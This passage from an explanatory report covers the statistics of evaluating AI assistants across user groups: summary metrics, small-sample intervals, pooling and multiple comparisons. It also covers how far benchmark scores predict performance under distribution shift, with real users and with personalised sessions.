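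Outsiders can't produce the first row of the Amazon table for a commercial assistant, but they can use existing customers as the reference. They can also test everyone on the same number of tasks and report the worst results as well as the average.

### Two assistants and six summaries

Evaluators can combine separate scores into one number in several ways, and the choice can determine which assistant ranks first. The table gives invented success rates for a shop with familiar customers and three new groups. To keep the arithmetic simple, every customer in a group has the same chance of success.

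| | Share of customers | Assistant A | Assistant B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar customers | 60% | 96% | 90% | A |
| New group 1 | 20% | 90% | 76% | A |
| New group 2 | 15% | 84% | 70% | A |
| New group 3 | 5% | 40% | 66% | B |
| **Average** | | 90.2% | 83.0% | A |
| **10th percentile across customers** | | 84% | 70% | A |
| **Gap, familiar minus new** | | 14.5 points | 17.5 points | A |
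| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 40% | 66% | B |
| **Mean of the worst-served tenth** | | 62% | 68% | B |
| **Ratio of errors, new to familiar** | | 4.6 | 2.8 | B |

The 10th percentile doesn't show assistant A's failure, because group 3 makes up only 5% of customers and the customer at the 10th percentile belongs to group 2. In general, a low percentile can't show a problem confined to a group that makes up less than that percentage of customers, and unfamiliar users are often such a group.

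Worst-group accuracy does detect this problem, but it doesn't measure performance on the other groups. If assistant A's success rate for familiar customers fell from 96% to 50%, its worst-group accuracy would still be 40%.

The mean of the worst-served tenth is a compromise that averages the success rates of the 10% of customers whom the assistant serves worst, here all of group 3 and a third of group 2. Any group that makes up at least a tenth of customers must have an average success rate at least as high, even if nobody has thought to define that group. This guarantee holds for true success rates. Rates measured on four tasks each would make the mean far too low, for the same reason that they distort a percentile.

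The gap and the ratio rank the assistants differently because assistant A seldom fails familiar customers. It fails 4% of them and 18.5% of new customers, a gap of 14.5 points and a ratio of 4.6. Assistant B fails 10% and 27.5%, a larger gap of 17.5 points but a smaller ratio of 2.8. The ranking by ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts failures or successes. New customers succeed 85% as often as familiar ones with assistant A and 81% as often with B, so A treats the groups more equally when the ratio is based on successes.

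A shop should probably choose assistant A and find another way to serve group 3, while a clinic where A would give group 3 patients the wrong advice might reasonably choose B. Both buyers need the first four rows, so a report should always include them. If the report also gives a single summary, the evaluator should choose it before seeing the results, because either assistant can rank higher depending on which of the six summaries is used.

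### HARMONY: finding groups inside a benchmark

Some benchmarks have not been sorted into groups. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) look for divisions within the benchmark itself and then measure how evenly a model's accuracy is spread across them. They call this measure HARMONY.

The method starts from the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token as it answers a question. Two questions count as similar if those probabilities are close, by a version of the KL divergence that MAUVE also uses. An algorithm sorts the questions into between 2 and 20 clusters, choosing the number that separates them best. Each cluster i contains a share wᵢ of the questions, and the model has accuracy aᵢ on it. With μ as the overall accuracy, the next step gives each cluster a weight that shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the average:

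Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ

HARMONY is the entropy of these weights, divided by its largest possible value for k clusters:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

The metric is 1 if all clusters have the same size and accuracy, and it approaches 0 if nearly all the weight falls on one cluster. A low value can therefore mean that accuracy is uneven, that one subject dominates the benchmark, or both.

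Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied this to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2 families. They then made the benchmarks more balanced by removing questions that were very similar to others, and measured accuracy again. Accuracy on BoolQ, the test of yes/no questions, changed comparatively little. This may be because accuracy was similar across topics. Qwen3-14B scored 89.3% overall and between 86.1% and 93.6% on all ten topics, so a different mix of topics would give much the same average. Accuracy on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, often shifted by a statistically significant amount, so a hospital that relies on a model's PubMedQA average should check which kinds of question produced it.

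The researchers had removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY, which could have explained the larger shifts. They repeated the experiment, removing the same share of questions from every benchmark, with shares ranging from 10% to 50%, and found the same pattern.

HARMONY can miss badly served users because a model that is equally poor at everything scores well. The smallest Qwen3 model answered 47.2% of college biology questions correctly and had a HARMONY of 0.951, while Qwen3-14B answered 91.0% correctly and had a HARMONY of 0.859.

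The measure also does not reflect the size of the differences between clusters, because b grows with them. b is about 1.5 times the median distance between the clusters' accuracies and their median, with a minimum of 2 percentage points. Suppose one model scores 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% on four clusters of equal size, and another scores 78%, 76%, 74% and 72%. Both have a HARMONY of 0.93, although the first model's scores span 30 points and the second's span 6.

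The clusters also differ from model to model. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues used one fixed set of clusters for every model, benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but individual HARMONY values changed by 0.109 on average, more than the difference between the two biology scores. They recommend using HARMONY alongside accuracy and the separate scores. HARMONY also can't detect problems affecting people whose requests aren't in the benchmark.

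### How uncertain a small group's score is

In the same study, Qwen3-4B beat the much larger Qwen3-14B on electromagnetism, by 83.3% to 66.7%. The college physics test has only six questions on the subject, so the smaller model got five right and the larger one four.

Groups of users have the same problem. The oldest group of dialect speakers on τ-Bench had 22 members with four tasks each, which makes 88 conversations, and the assistant succeeded 33.4% of the time. The usual 95% interval for a success rate p measured on n independent conversations is

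p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For this group it gives 33.4% ± 9.9 points. But the conversations aren't independent, because four of them come from each person, and somebody who confuses the assistant once is more likely to do so again. The within-person correlation ρ measures how alike one person's results are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than those of strangers and 1 if each person always succeeds or always fails. With m tasks per person, the correlation multiplies the variance by

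design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1.6. The 88 conversations give only as much information as 55 independent ones, and the interval widens to about ±12.5 points. The real success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 46%.

To narrow the interval, an evaluator should recruit more people before adding tasks. With the same correlation, giving each of the 22 people eight tasks instead of four would reduce the margin to ±10.8 points. Recruiting another 22 people at four tasks each would reduce it to ±8.8 with the same number of conversations. Even an unlimited number of tasks for the original 22 people could not reduce the margin below ±8.8, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which 22 people took part.

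The same applies to test questions that share a source, such as several questions about one passage. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) covers how to plan such tests. It cites a 2025 position paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, who advise against using the usual formula when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points.

The formula works well enough for 88 conversations and a success rate near one third, but it fails badly near 0% or 100%. If an assistant succeeds in all of 20 conversations, the formula gives 100% ± 0, which implies no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) lists the shortage of guidance for tests with fewer than 100 items as a gap in current research, and many tests of unfamiliar users are that small.

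None of these intervals accounts for the choice of tasks. Every τ-Bench shopper drew from the same 18 tasks, and a different 18 might have given a different result.

### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Suppose an assistant succeeds half the time with everybody, and an evaluator tests 20 groups of 22 people, giving each person four tasks. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the lowest-scoring group will, by chance, have a measured success rate of about 37% on average. With five groups, it would be about 42%. The lowest score therefore tends to fall as the number of groups rises, even if the assistant treats them all alike. A developer who tests 20 groups and publishes the lowest score will seem to have a less fair product than a rival who does the same with five.

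Worst-group scores are also unstable. When Koh and colleagues repeated the training on online comments, the standard deviation between runs was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for worst-group accuracy.

One remedy is to split the people in each group at random, use the first half to identify the worst group, and report that group's score from the second half. This removes the bias but halves an already small sample.

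Partial pooling uses all the data. It moves each group's score towards the average of all groups, and moves it further if the score is less certain:

pooled score = overall average + λ · (group's score − overall average)

λ = variance of true rates between groups / (variance of true rates between groups + sampling variance)

Suppose the groups average 50% and their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. A group of 22 people scores 34%, with a standard error of 6.4 points. Then λ = 25 / (25 + 41) = 0.38, and the pooled score is 44%. If a group of 220 people had scored 34%, λ would be 0.86 and the pooled score 36%. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* draws on small area estimation, a branch of survey statistics that uses such models to improve estimates for areas with few respondents.

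Pooled scores are more accurate on average, but they can mislead about unfamiliar users. Pooling changes the scores of the smallest groups most, and those may be the groups that the assistant really does serve badly. If the 22 people in the example have a true success rate of 34%, the pooled score hides most of the problem. A report should therefore print the raw score next to the pooled one, and the evaluator should treat a low raw score in a small group as a reason to recruit more of its members.

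Comparing many groups with a reference also produces false alarms. If an evaluator runs 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level and no real gaps exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 needs a p-value below 0.0025. Holm's method is never stricter and often more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that isn't significant. The dialect gap among the oldest shoppers, with a p-value of 0.001, would remain significant under either correction in a set of 40 comparisons. Corrections also make real gaps easier to miss, so an evaluator shouldn't report a gap as zero just because it isn't significant after correction.

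Any correction for multiple comparisons depends on counting every comparison made. An evaluator who looks at the results by age, country, device and time of day, then reports only the worst, has made far more comparisons than the report shows. Evaluators can guard against this by writing down the groups before the test, as Seshadri and colleagues in effect did by recruiting separately for each dialect and age band.

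*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a paper about public leaderboards, favours the opposite approach, in which a leaderboard's users choose and explore groups themselves. They may well find a problem that no developer listed in advance. The two approaches can be combined if the evaluator treats what users find as a hypothesis and tests it on new people.

### People who belong to several groups

Scores by dialect and scores by age can both look tolerable even when the assistant does badly with older dialect speakers. On τ-Bench, the dialect gap was more than twice as large among the oldest shoppers as among the youngest, and a table with one row per dialect would not have shown this difference.

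Some gaps in accuracy appear only when two conditions change together. In one WILDS dataset, models identify land use from satellite images. Their accuracy differed between regions only when the test images also came from later years than the training images, so testing each region on images from familiar years would have missed the problem. The Amazon data showed no such effect, since accuracy varied about as much between reviewers who were in the training data as between those who were not.

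No evaluator can test every combination. Three age bands, four language backgrounds and five countries make 60 groups, so 2,400 conversations would give each group only 40. Evaluators can instead choose in advance a few combinations where they have reason to expect trouble, and recruit enough people for those. For the rest, they can use partial pooling, which starts with what age, language and country would each predict separately and adjusts the estimate for each combination as its own data accumulate.

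Groups can also overlap. A comment that mentions both women and Muslims counts towards two groups in WILDS, and a bilingual customer may belong to two language groups. A report can use overlapping groups, but their totals add up to more than the number of people tested, and comparisons between them are not independent.

### Refusals and people who give up

If an assistant succeeds in 70% of conversations, the other 30% may include wrong answers, refusals, and customers who lost patience. These failures need different fixes. If the assistant sends a refund to the wrong card, the developer has to improve its accuracy, but if it refuses a request unnecessarily, the developer may have to change its safety training or instructions. Refusals can also be concentrated in one group of users, as the biography experiments showed. An evaluator should count correct refusals, such as turning down a refund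 that the shop's rules forbid, as successes.

People who give up are the easiest to leave out of the figures, because some evaluators score only completed conversations. Suppose 100 familiar customers and 100 new ones try an assistant. Of the familiar customers, 80 succeed, 15 get a wrong result and 5 give up. Of the new ones, 60 succeed, 15 get a wrong result and 25 give up. The gap in success is 20 points. Among completed conversations, the success rates are 84% (80 of 95) and 80% (60 of 75), so the gap shrinks to 4 points. The assistant seems fairer by this measure because more of the new customers gave up and were not counted. Success rates should be calculated over everyone who started a conversation.

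### A table to fill in

A report should first name the model, its version and the dates of the test, and say whether real or simulated people played the users. It should also give how and when the evaluator chose the groups, the evidence that each condition is new, the stage of training to which it is new, and whether an oracle model or a human baseline was available. The results can then go into a table like this one, which has invented figures for an assistant tested on four tasks per person. The intervals assume a within-person correlation of 0.2.

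| Condition | People | Conversations | Success, % (95% interval) | Wrong, % | Refused, % | Gave up, % | Gap from reference, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, under 55 (reference) | 200 | 800 | 81 (±3.4) | 13 | 2 | 4 | |
| Standard English, 55 and over | 50 | 200 | 78 (±7.3) | 14 | 2 | 6 | 3 (±8.0) |
| Dialect, under 55 | 100 | 400 | 74 (±5.4) | 17 | 2 | 7 | 7 (±6.4) |
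| Dialect, 55 and over | 25 | 100 | 58 (±12.2) | 22 | 3 | 17 | 23 (±12.7) |

With more than a handful of groups, the evaluator should add a column for pooled scores. Even the three comparisons here need a correction, which widens the last two margins to about 7.9 and 15.5 points. The 23-point gap for older dialect speakers is still significant after the correction, but the 7-point gap for younger ones is not. Of those 23 points, 13 come from people who gave up, 9 from wrong results and 1 from refusals, so the developer should start by reading the conversations that older dialect speakers abandoned.

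## What standard benchmark scores predict

Filling in a table like that takes hundreds of conversations, and the developer has to repeat them for each new version of the assistant. A benchmark score takes far less work to get, and companies usually publish one on the day a model comes out. If benchmark scores predicted performance with new users and subjects, an evaluator could skip most of the testing. The scores are very precise predictors for many image classifiers, but the evidence for assistants is thinner and less encouraging.

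### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 image classifiers, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, on pictures like those in their training data and on pictures that differed from it, such as satellite images from later years. For most of these shifts in the data, plotting each model's two scores against each other on a probit scale gave points close to a straight line.

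The probit of a percentage is the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, of 80% is 0.84, of 90% is 1.28 and of 99% is 2.33. The scale stretches the top of the range, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to about 61%. On this scale, the line is

probit(new score) = slope · probit(old score) + intercept

On a hypothetical line with a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3, a model that scores 80% on the old test has a predicted probit of 0.9 × 0.84 − 0.3 = 0.46 on the new one, or a score of 67.6%. A model that scores 90% on the old test has a predicted score of 80.3%. The drop between tests is smaller for the better model, 9.7 points instead of 12.4, even though both models are on the same line.

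Miller and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for. R² was 0.997 when the new pictures came from a second attempt to build the same collection, and 0.984 for the satellite images. Changing a model's design, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data only moved it along the line.

The relation was weak in three cases. One was random (Gaussian) noise added to small photographs, where R² fell to 0.44. Another was a version of a wildlife-camera test that divided old and new data differently. The most worrying was Camelyon17, in which models look for tumours in tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on the new one, so the first score barely predicted the second.

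Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why lines appear. In their model, a classifier separates two kinds of picture with a weighted sum of features, and the probit of its accuracy equals the strength of the signal it picks up divided by the noise. If the new condition cuts every signal to 70% of its old strength and leaves the noise unchanged, every classifier's probit also falls to 70%, which gives a line with a slope of 0.7.

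The theory requires the noise to keep the same pattern of variation after the shift, and an experiment supports this. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when the added noise varied in the same pattern as the photographs. The theory also requires that the models learned nothing about the shift in training. A model trained on data resembling the new condition can do better than the line predicts, and an assistant trained on much of the web may well have trained on such data.

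Even a perfect line can't be used for prediction until someone has run several models on both tests to find its slope and intercept. Suppose a shop tests ten assistants on requests in a dialect and gets the invented line above. It can then predict that an eleventh assistant with 85% on the benchmark will succeed with 73.7% of the dialect requests. The shop would need to fit a new line for a different dialect.

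### Effective robustness

A model can do well in a new condition because it is good at everything or because it copes unusually well with that condition. To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as performance beyond what the line predicts:

effective robustness = new score − β(old score)

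Here β is the line, converted back to percentages. The paper fits it to standard models, so a standard model should have an effective robustness of about zero. In the paper's example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The example's invented line predicts scores of 67.6% and 80.3%, so the first model has an effective robustness of +7.4 points and the second −4.3. The second model still scores one point higher in the new condition, and a customer would have no reason to prefer the first.

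Effective robustness can therefore rise while users get worse service. Suppose an assistant scores 90% on the standard benchmark and 80.3% with new users, and a developer's changes lower those scores to 80% and 72%. Effective robustness rises from 0 to +4.4, but the score with new users falls by 8.3 points. Taori and colleagues define relative robustness as the new version's score in the new condition minus the old version's, which here is −8.3. They found the same conflict in real classifiers. Those trained to resist deliberate attacks scored an average of 6.7 points above the line on a test of similar video frames, but among models of one common design, they were 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary versions.

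The study covered 204 models that classify pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most techniques meant to improve robustness produced no gain on natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several of these shifts, and it didn't always help. One model trained on 300 million pictures fell slightly below the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) points out that the amount of data alone can't explain the gains, because training on random subsets of the same collection changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. This suggests that training an assistant on another million requests from existing customers would raise its scores on both familiar and unfamiliar requests, but it would do no better on the unfamiliar ones than its benchmark score predicts.

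An evaluator can also bend the line by accident. ImageNet-A, one of the tests, contains only pictures that one model, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on these pictures, while scores rose steeply among more accurate models. A developer who builds a test from the current assistant's failures should expect the same bend. The next version will seem much better, partly because the test was chosen to be as hard as possible for its predecessor.

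### When a better score goes with worse results

The line can also curve when the two conditions contain the same groups in different proportions. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 image models on each of several datasets in which, for example, 90% of the pictures came from a majority group and 10% from a minority. Their plots of minority-group accuracy against majority-group accuracy formed a crescent.

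The curve was most pronounced when the training data contained a misleading shortcut. If most of the cats in the training pictures are indoors and most of the dogs are outdoors, a model can do well on the majority by looking at the background, but it will get outdoor cats wrong. A controlled experiment confirmed that a stronger shortcut produced a more pronounced curve. Over part of the range, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority.

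The benchmark average can still rise, as the invented shop's did when results improved for its familiar users and worsened for its unfamiliar ones. Liang and colleagues also found that methods that estimate accuracy from agreement between models overestimated it when shortcuts were present.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that accuracy on new data can fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. They returned to Camelyon17 with ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each many times, varying the random starting point and the length of training. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better on the familiar hospitals did slightly worse on the new one. The pattern became obvious when they also forced the versions to rely on different features. Accuracy on the new hospital then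 rose with accuracy on the familiar ones up to a point, and fell beyond it.

They also explain why earlier studies saw no such pattern. When they kept only the versions with a fixed length of training and plotted all ten networks together, the points spread out vertically and the downward slopes were no longer visible. A study that compares finished models of many designs may not include the versions in which one score rises as the other falls.

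The hospital result calls for caution because familiar-hospital scores covered a narrow range without the method that forces variety, and that method produces models that nobody would normally deploy. But the team then used ordinary training methods on five other datasets and found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of them. These results and the straight lines of Miller and colleagues can both be right. Across models from terrible to excellent, a better benchmark score usually goes with better results elsewhere, but the relation can reverse among near-finished versions of one model, which are the versions a developer chooses between for release. Teney and colleagues warn that selecting models by their scores on familiar data can exclude the ones that do best under a shift.

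There is some evidence of this in language too. Teney and colleagues found an inverse pattern in another team's published results on three tests of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Training data for this task is known to contain shortcuts, and the three tests were built to penalise models that rely on them. That other team's question-answering results, which involved milder shifts, showed the usual positive relation.

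### Language models and the choice of reference

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of the line on language models. It covers over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, and uses SQuAD as the familiar test and 15 other question-answering datasets as the new conditions. The passages in these datasets come from sources such as film plots, medical articles and Amazon reviews.

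Models fine-tuned on the whole SQuAD training set followed a single trend, whatever their design. Effective robustness varied little with model size, and methods meant to improve it had no effect. But models that answered from a prompt, with a few examples or none, were well above the trend. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model with examples in its prompt by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. For GPT-style models, fine-tuning on 1,024 examples instead of 16 lowered effective robustness.

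This is encouraging for today's assistants, which also work from prompts, but the relation varies between tasks. *GLUE-X* (2022) found a linear relation overall for the language models it tested, but an extremely weak one on both of its tasks that involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing. More importantly, the fine-tuned models had trained for SQuAD and the prompted ones had not. A model that hasn't trained for the reference test will score lower on it, so the line will predict a low score elsewhere, and the model will look robust when it beats that prediction.

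*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the reference test was drawn from YFCC. Both comparisons used the same models and the same new condition, so the result depended entirely on which familiar test the evaluator chose as the reference.

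Their solution is to predict the new score from both familiar tests at once. They use the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the top of the range much as the probit does:

logit(predicted score) = w₁ · logit(score on test 1) + w₂ · logit(score on test 2) + b

Fitting the equation to many models gives the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. When ImageNet was the only reference, models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned pictures, scored an average of 6.0 points higher than predicted. Using both references reduced that gap to zero and, on one set of new pictures, raised R² from 0.216 to 0.982.

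Adding a second predictor always improves the fit to the models used for fitting, so it is better to test it on models left out of the fit. For two left-out LAION models downloaded from elsewhere, the apparent advantage fell from 22.6 points to 1.3 on average, although 7.5 points remained on one of the four test sets. Most of the apparent advantage had therefore come from the choice of reference.

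An evaluator of commercial assistants can't copy this method, because it requires a test that matches each model's training data, and developers don't disclose that data. Adding more references may not help either. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) found no evident linear trend among image models trained on a wide range of datasets. Effective robustness is therefore most useful for comparing copies of one open model with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning. A difference in effective robustness between two companies' assistants may mostly reflect what each company trained on.

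Contamination causes the opposite error. If an assistant is on the invented line and leaked questions raise its benchmark score from 80% to 90%, its effective robustness drops from 0 to −12.7 points, even though its performance for users has not changed.

A model with high effective robustness in one new condition may not have it in others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* sets out a way to test whether it does. For each version of a model, the evaluator subtracts the score predicted by the familiar test from the actual score in each of two new conditions, then checks whether the two differences are correlated across versions. Without the subtraction, nearly any two conditions would seem related, because better models tend to do better on both. For images, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* reports that different shifts tend to hurt different kinds of models.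 Evaluators should not assume that an assistant that copes unusually well with dialect will also cope unusually well with tax law.

### Ranking and level

Benchmark scores can be used to predict two things about a new condition: which of several models will do best, and how well each will do. On the invented line, the order of the models never changes, because the line slopes upwards, but every benchmark score in the usual range is around 10 points higher than the score in the new condition. Knowing the order is enough for a shop that has already decided to buy an assistant, but not for a clinic that will deploy one only if it is right 90% of the time.

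Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues tested both predictions in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). They took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, and had GPT-4o mini reword each question in five ways. Then 34 models, mostly open ones from 2023 and 2024, answered the original and reworded questions. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable, but their scores dropped significantly on the reworded questions.

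The ranking's stability is less impressive than it sounds, because the models' scores varied so widely. Average scores on the original questions ran from 24% to 87%, and six models scored 24%, about what guessing would give. The 34 models form 561 pairs, and in 168 of those, one model is at chance and the other is above it. Rewording the questions can hardly reverse the order of such a pair. Buyers are more likely to compare Mistral Large, at 87%, with Qwen2.5-72B, at 86%, than with a model that scores at chance, and those two could change places while the ranking of all 34 stayed almost intact. An evaluator who reports that a ranking held should also report how often it held among models within a few points of each other.

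Rewording by a language model is also an easier test than rewriting by speakers of African American Vernacular English. The four models in the earlier table kept their order on the dialect questions too, but the gaps between them changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 3.3 points in standard English and by 9.4 in the dialect, so a buyer who treated the two as nearly equal based on the first figure would have underestimated the gap for dialect speakers.

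Rankings can also change when the wording of a benchmark stays the same. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) questions the practice of weighting every benchmark item equally. A model's results on different items are correlated, partly because some items are similar in meaning and partly because they cause models to fail in the same way. Accounting for these correlations can change the rankings on major benchmarks.

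Suppose half of a benchmark is maths and half is law. Assistant A scores 90% on maths and 70% on law, and assistant B scores 76% and 80%. A averages 80% on the benchmark and B averages 78%, but for a user whose questions are four-fifths law, A would average 74% and B 79.2%. A low HARMONY value is one sign that a benchmark average may hide such differences.

### Adding a person to the benchmark

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave each question to a person, who answered it with a chatbot's help, whereas the studies above gave the model the complete question. It used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, and two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Participants could write to the chatbot however they liked and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Some went straight to the chatbot, and others first tried the question on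 their own.

Because the questions were the same throughout, the researchers could compare scores on each question for the person alone, the model alone, and the two together. They tested the model alone in two formats. In the usual benchmark format, it had to reply with a single letter. In the other, it could answer freely, and GPT-4o then identified which option it had chosen.

The single-letter score predicted poorly how well people did with the model. It was off by an average of 21 percentage points across the ten combinations of model and subject. Letting the model answer freely cut the error to 10 points. About half of the error therefore came from the artificial answer format, which an evaluator can fix without recruiting participants.

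The remaining 10 points are the net result of two effects. People leave out parts of the question or phrase it ambiguously, which lowers the score, much as in the Oxford study of medical chatbots. They also catch some of the model's mistakes, which raises it. On mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Llama made more mistakes for people to catch, and adding a person caused no further drop in its mathematics score.

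As a result, the difference between the models shrank. GPT-4o led Llama by an average of 25 points when each worked alone, but by only 9 with people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 with people who tried the question first. GPT-4o still scored higher on average, but a company that paid extra for the 25-point advantage would have got between a fifth and about a third of it.

Results for individual questions were even less predictable. The model's accuracy alone had a correlation of about 0.45 with its accuracy when paired with a person, so one accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Measurement noise can't explain this, because two samples from the same source would have correlated at 0.88 or higher. Also taking into account how well people did on their own raised the correlation to 0.63 for those who went straight to the chatbot. A benchmark is therefore a weak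 guide to which questions people will get wrong with an assistant's help.

ChatBench covers only two models, so it provides little evidence about rankings in general. Its participants also worked on exam questions they had not written, with the full text in front of them. People with a problem of their own may know it better or, like the patients in the medical study, may not know which details matter, so the loss could be larger or smaller for them.

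### Blank sessions and logged-in users

A person who pastes in the exact text of a benchmark question may get a different answer from the one the model gave during testing. Evaluators normally send each question to a model with no record of earlier conversations, which researchers call a stateless or offline test. But many people use assistants while logged in to an account, and the assistant may draw on stored notes about them or on their earlier searches.

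For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each participant logged in, pasted in 13 set prompts and copied back the replies. The researchers sent the same prompts to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user history.

Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, and the replies to real users varied far more than the stateless model's. When asked for companies, the stateless model recommended Tesla 93% of the time, and the logged-in assistants 35%. This variation isn't necessarily a fault, since people with different interests may want different suggestions, but it means a stateless test can't show what a particular user will receive.

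The other four prompts were benchmark questions with a right answer, two on medicine and two on ethics. On one medical question, logged-in users received all four possible answers between them. But the researchers picked questions on which the models had given inconsistent answers in stateless tests, so these four can't be used to estimate the average drop in accuracy. The developer may also give assistants different standing instructions when users are logged in, so the users' histories may not account for all of the difference.

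Wang and colleagues simulated ten users by placing either WildChat conversations or a short personal profile before 514 MMLU questions. Scores varied more between these users than between repeated stateless runs. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any stateless run, which suggests that the added context lowered its score and didn't only make it more variable.

The researchers note that the top two models on a public leaderboard were 0.6 points apart, and that the first and fifth were 3.7 points apart, about as much as one model's score varied between simulated users. They conclude that personalisation is enough to reorder the leaderboard. This would follow if the same user history affected models differently, but if every model lost two points with the same user, the ranking would not change. Testing this requires giving several leading models the same set of histories,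 and the study simulated users for two models.

A stateless test resembles a first-time user's session more closely than a returning user's, because the assistant has no user history in either the test or a first session. If an evaluator uses a stateless score as the reference and regular customers as the new condition, the "unfamiliar" group is the one the assistant has the most information about. Evaluators should report what the assistant had stored about the user in each condition.

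### The questions people choose to ask

A benchmark fixes the questions in advance, while people decide for themselves what to give an assistant, usually on the basis of what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write the two kinds of performance as

benchmark performance = Σ p(x) · t(x)

performance in use = Σ h(x|f) · t(x)

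Here t(x) is 1 if the model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark gives each question a fixed weight p(x). In use, the weight is h(x|f), the share of people's questions to f that are x. This weight depends on the model because people ask each model what they think it can handle.

A better model can therefore do worse. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, though no human student would learn calculus in that order. On a benchmark with equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the first model scores 33% and the second 67%, and the second correctly answers every question that the first does.

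People who try the first model soon see its limits and give it only arithmetic, so it succeeds every time. People who see the second model solve a multivariable calculus problem assume it can also do the easier kind. They give it all three kinds in equal numbers, and it succeeds 67% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one gets right everything the other does and more, as long as neither is always right or always wrong. The proof shows only that some pattern of human choices would cause the reversal, and experiments are needed to find out whether people choose that way.

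They therefore collected 18,972 examples of what they call the human generalization function, which is how people go from one observed answer to a belief about other questions. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. People didn't change their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to prompt a change. Language models could partly predict the revisions, which means people generalise in consistent ways.

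The researchers used these predictions to estimate which questions people would give to each model. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes had serious consequences, and people should give a model only questions they were sure it could answer, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose, because brief interactions had made people overconfident.

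The result covers only models from 2024 or earlier. It also rests on predicted choices after very brief exposure, and nobody in the study relied on a model for real work. People who use an assistant every day have many more answers to learn from than first-time users or regular users asking their first question on a new subject. The effect should therefore be strongest in the latter two cases, where benchmarks are already least informative.

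An evaluator can test this by letting people try an assistant for a few minutes, asking which tasks from a list they would hand over, and then running the assistant on the whole list. The evaluator should report the number of chosen tasks along with the success rate on them. Suppose people have 99 questions, 33 of each kind. They give the arithmetic model only 33, and it answers them all correctly. They give the other model all 99, and it answers 66 correctly and 33 incorrectly. The other model has the lower success rate, but it is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

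## Grading answers and estimating error when trusted labels are scarce

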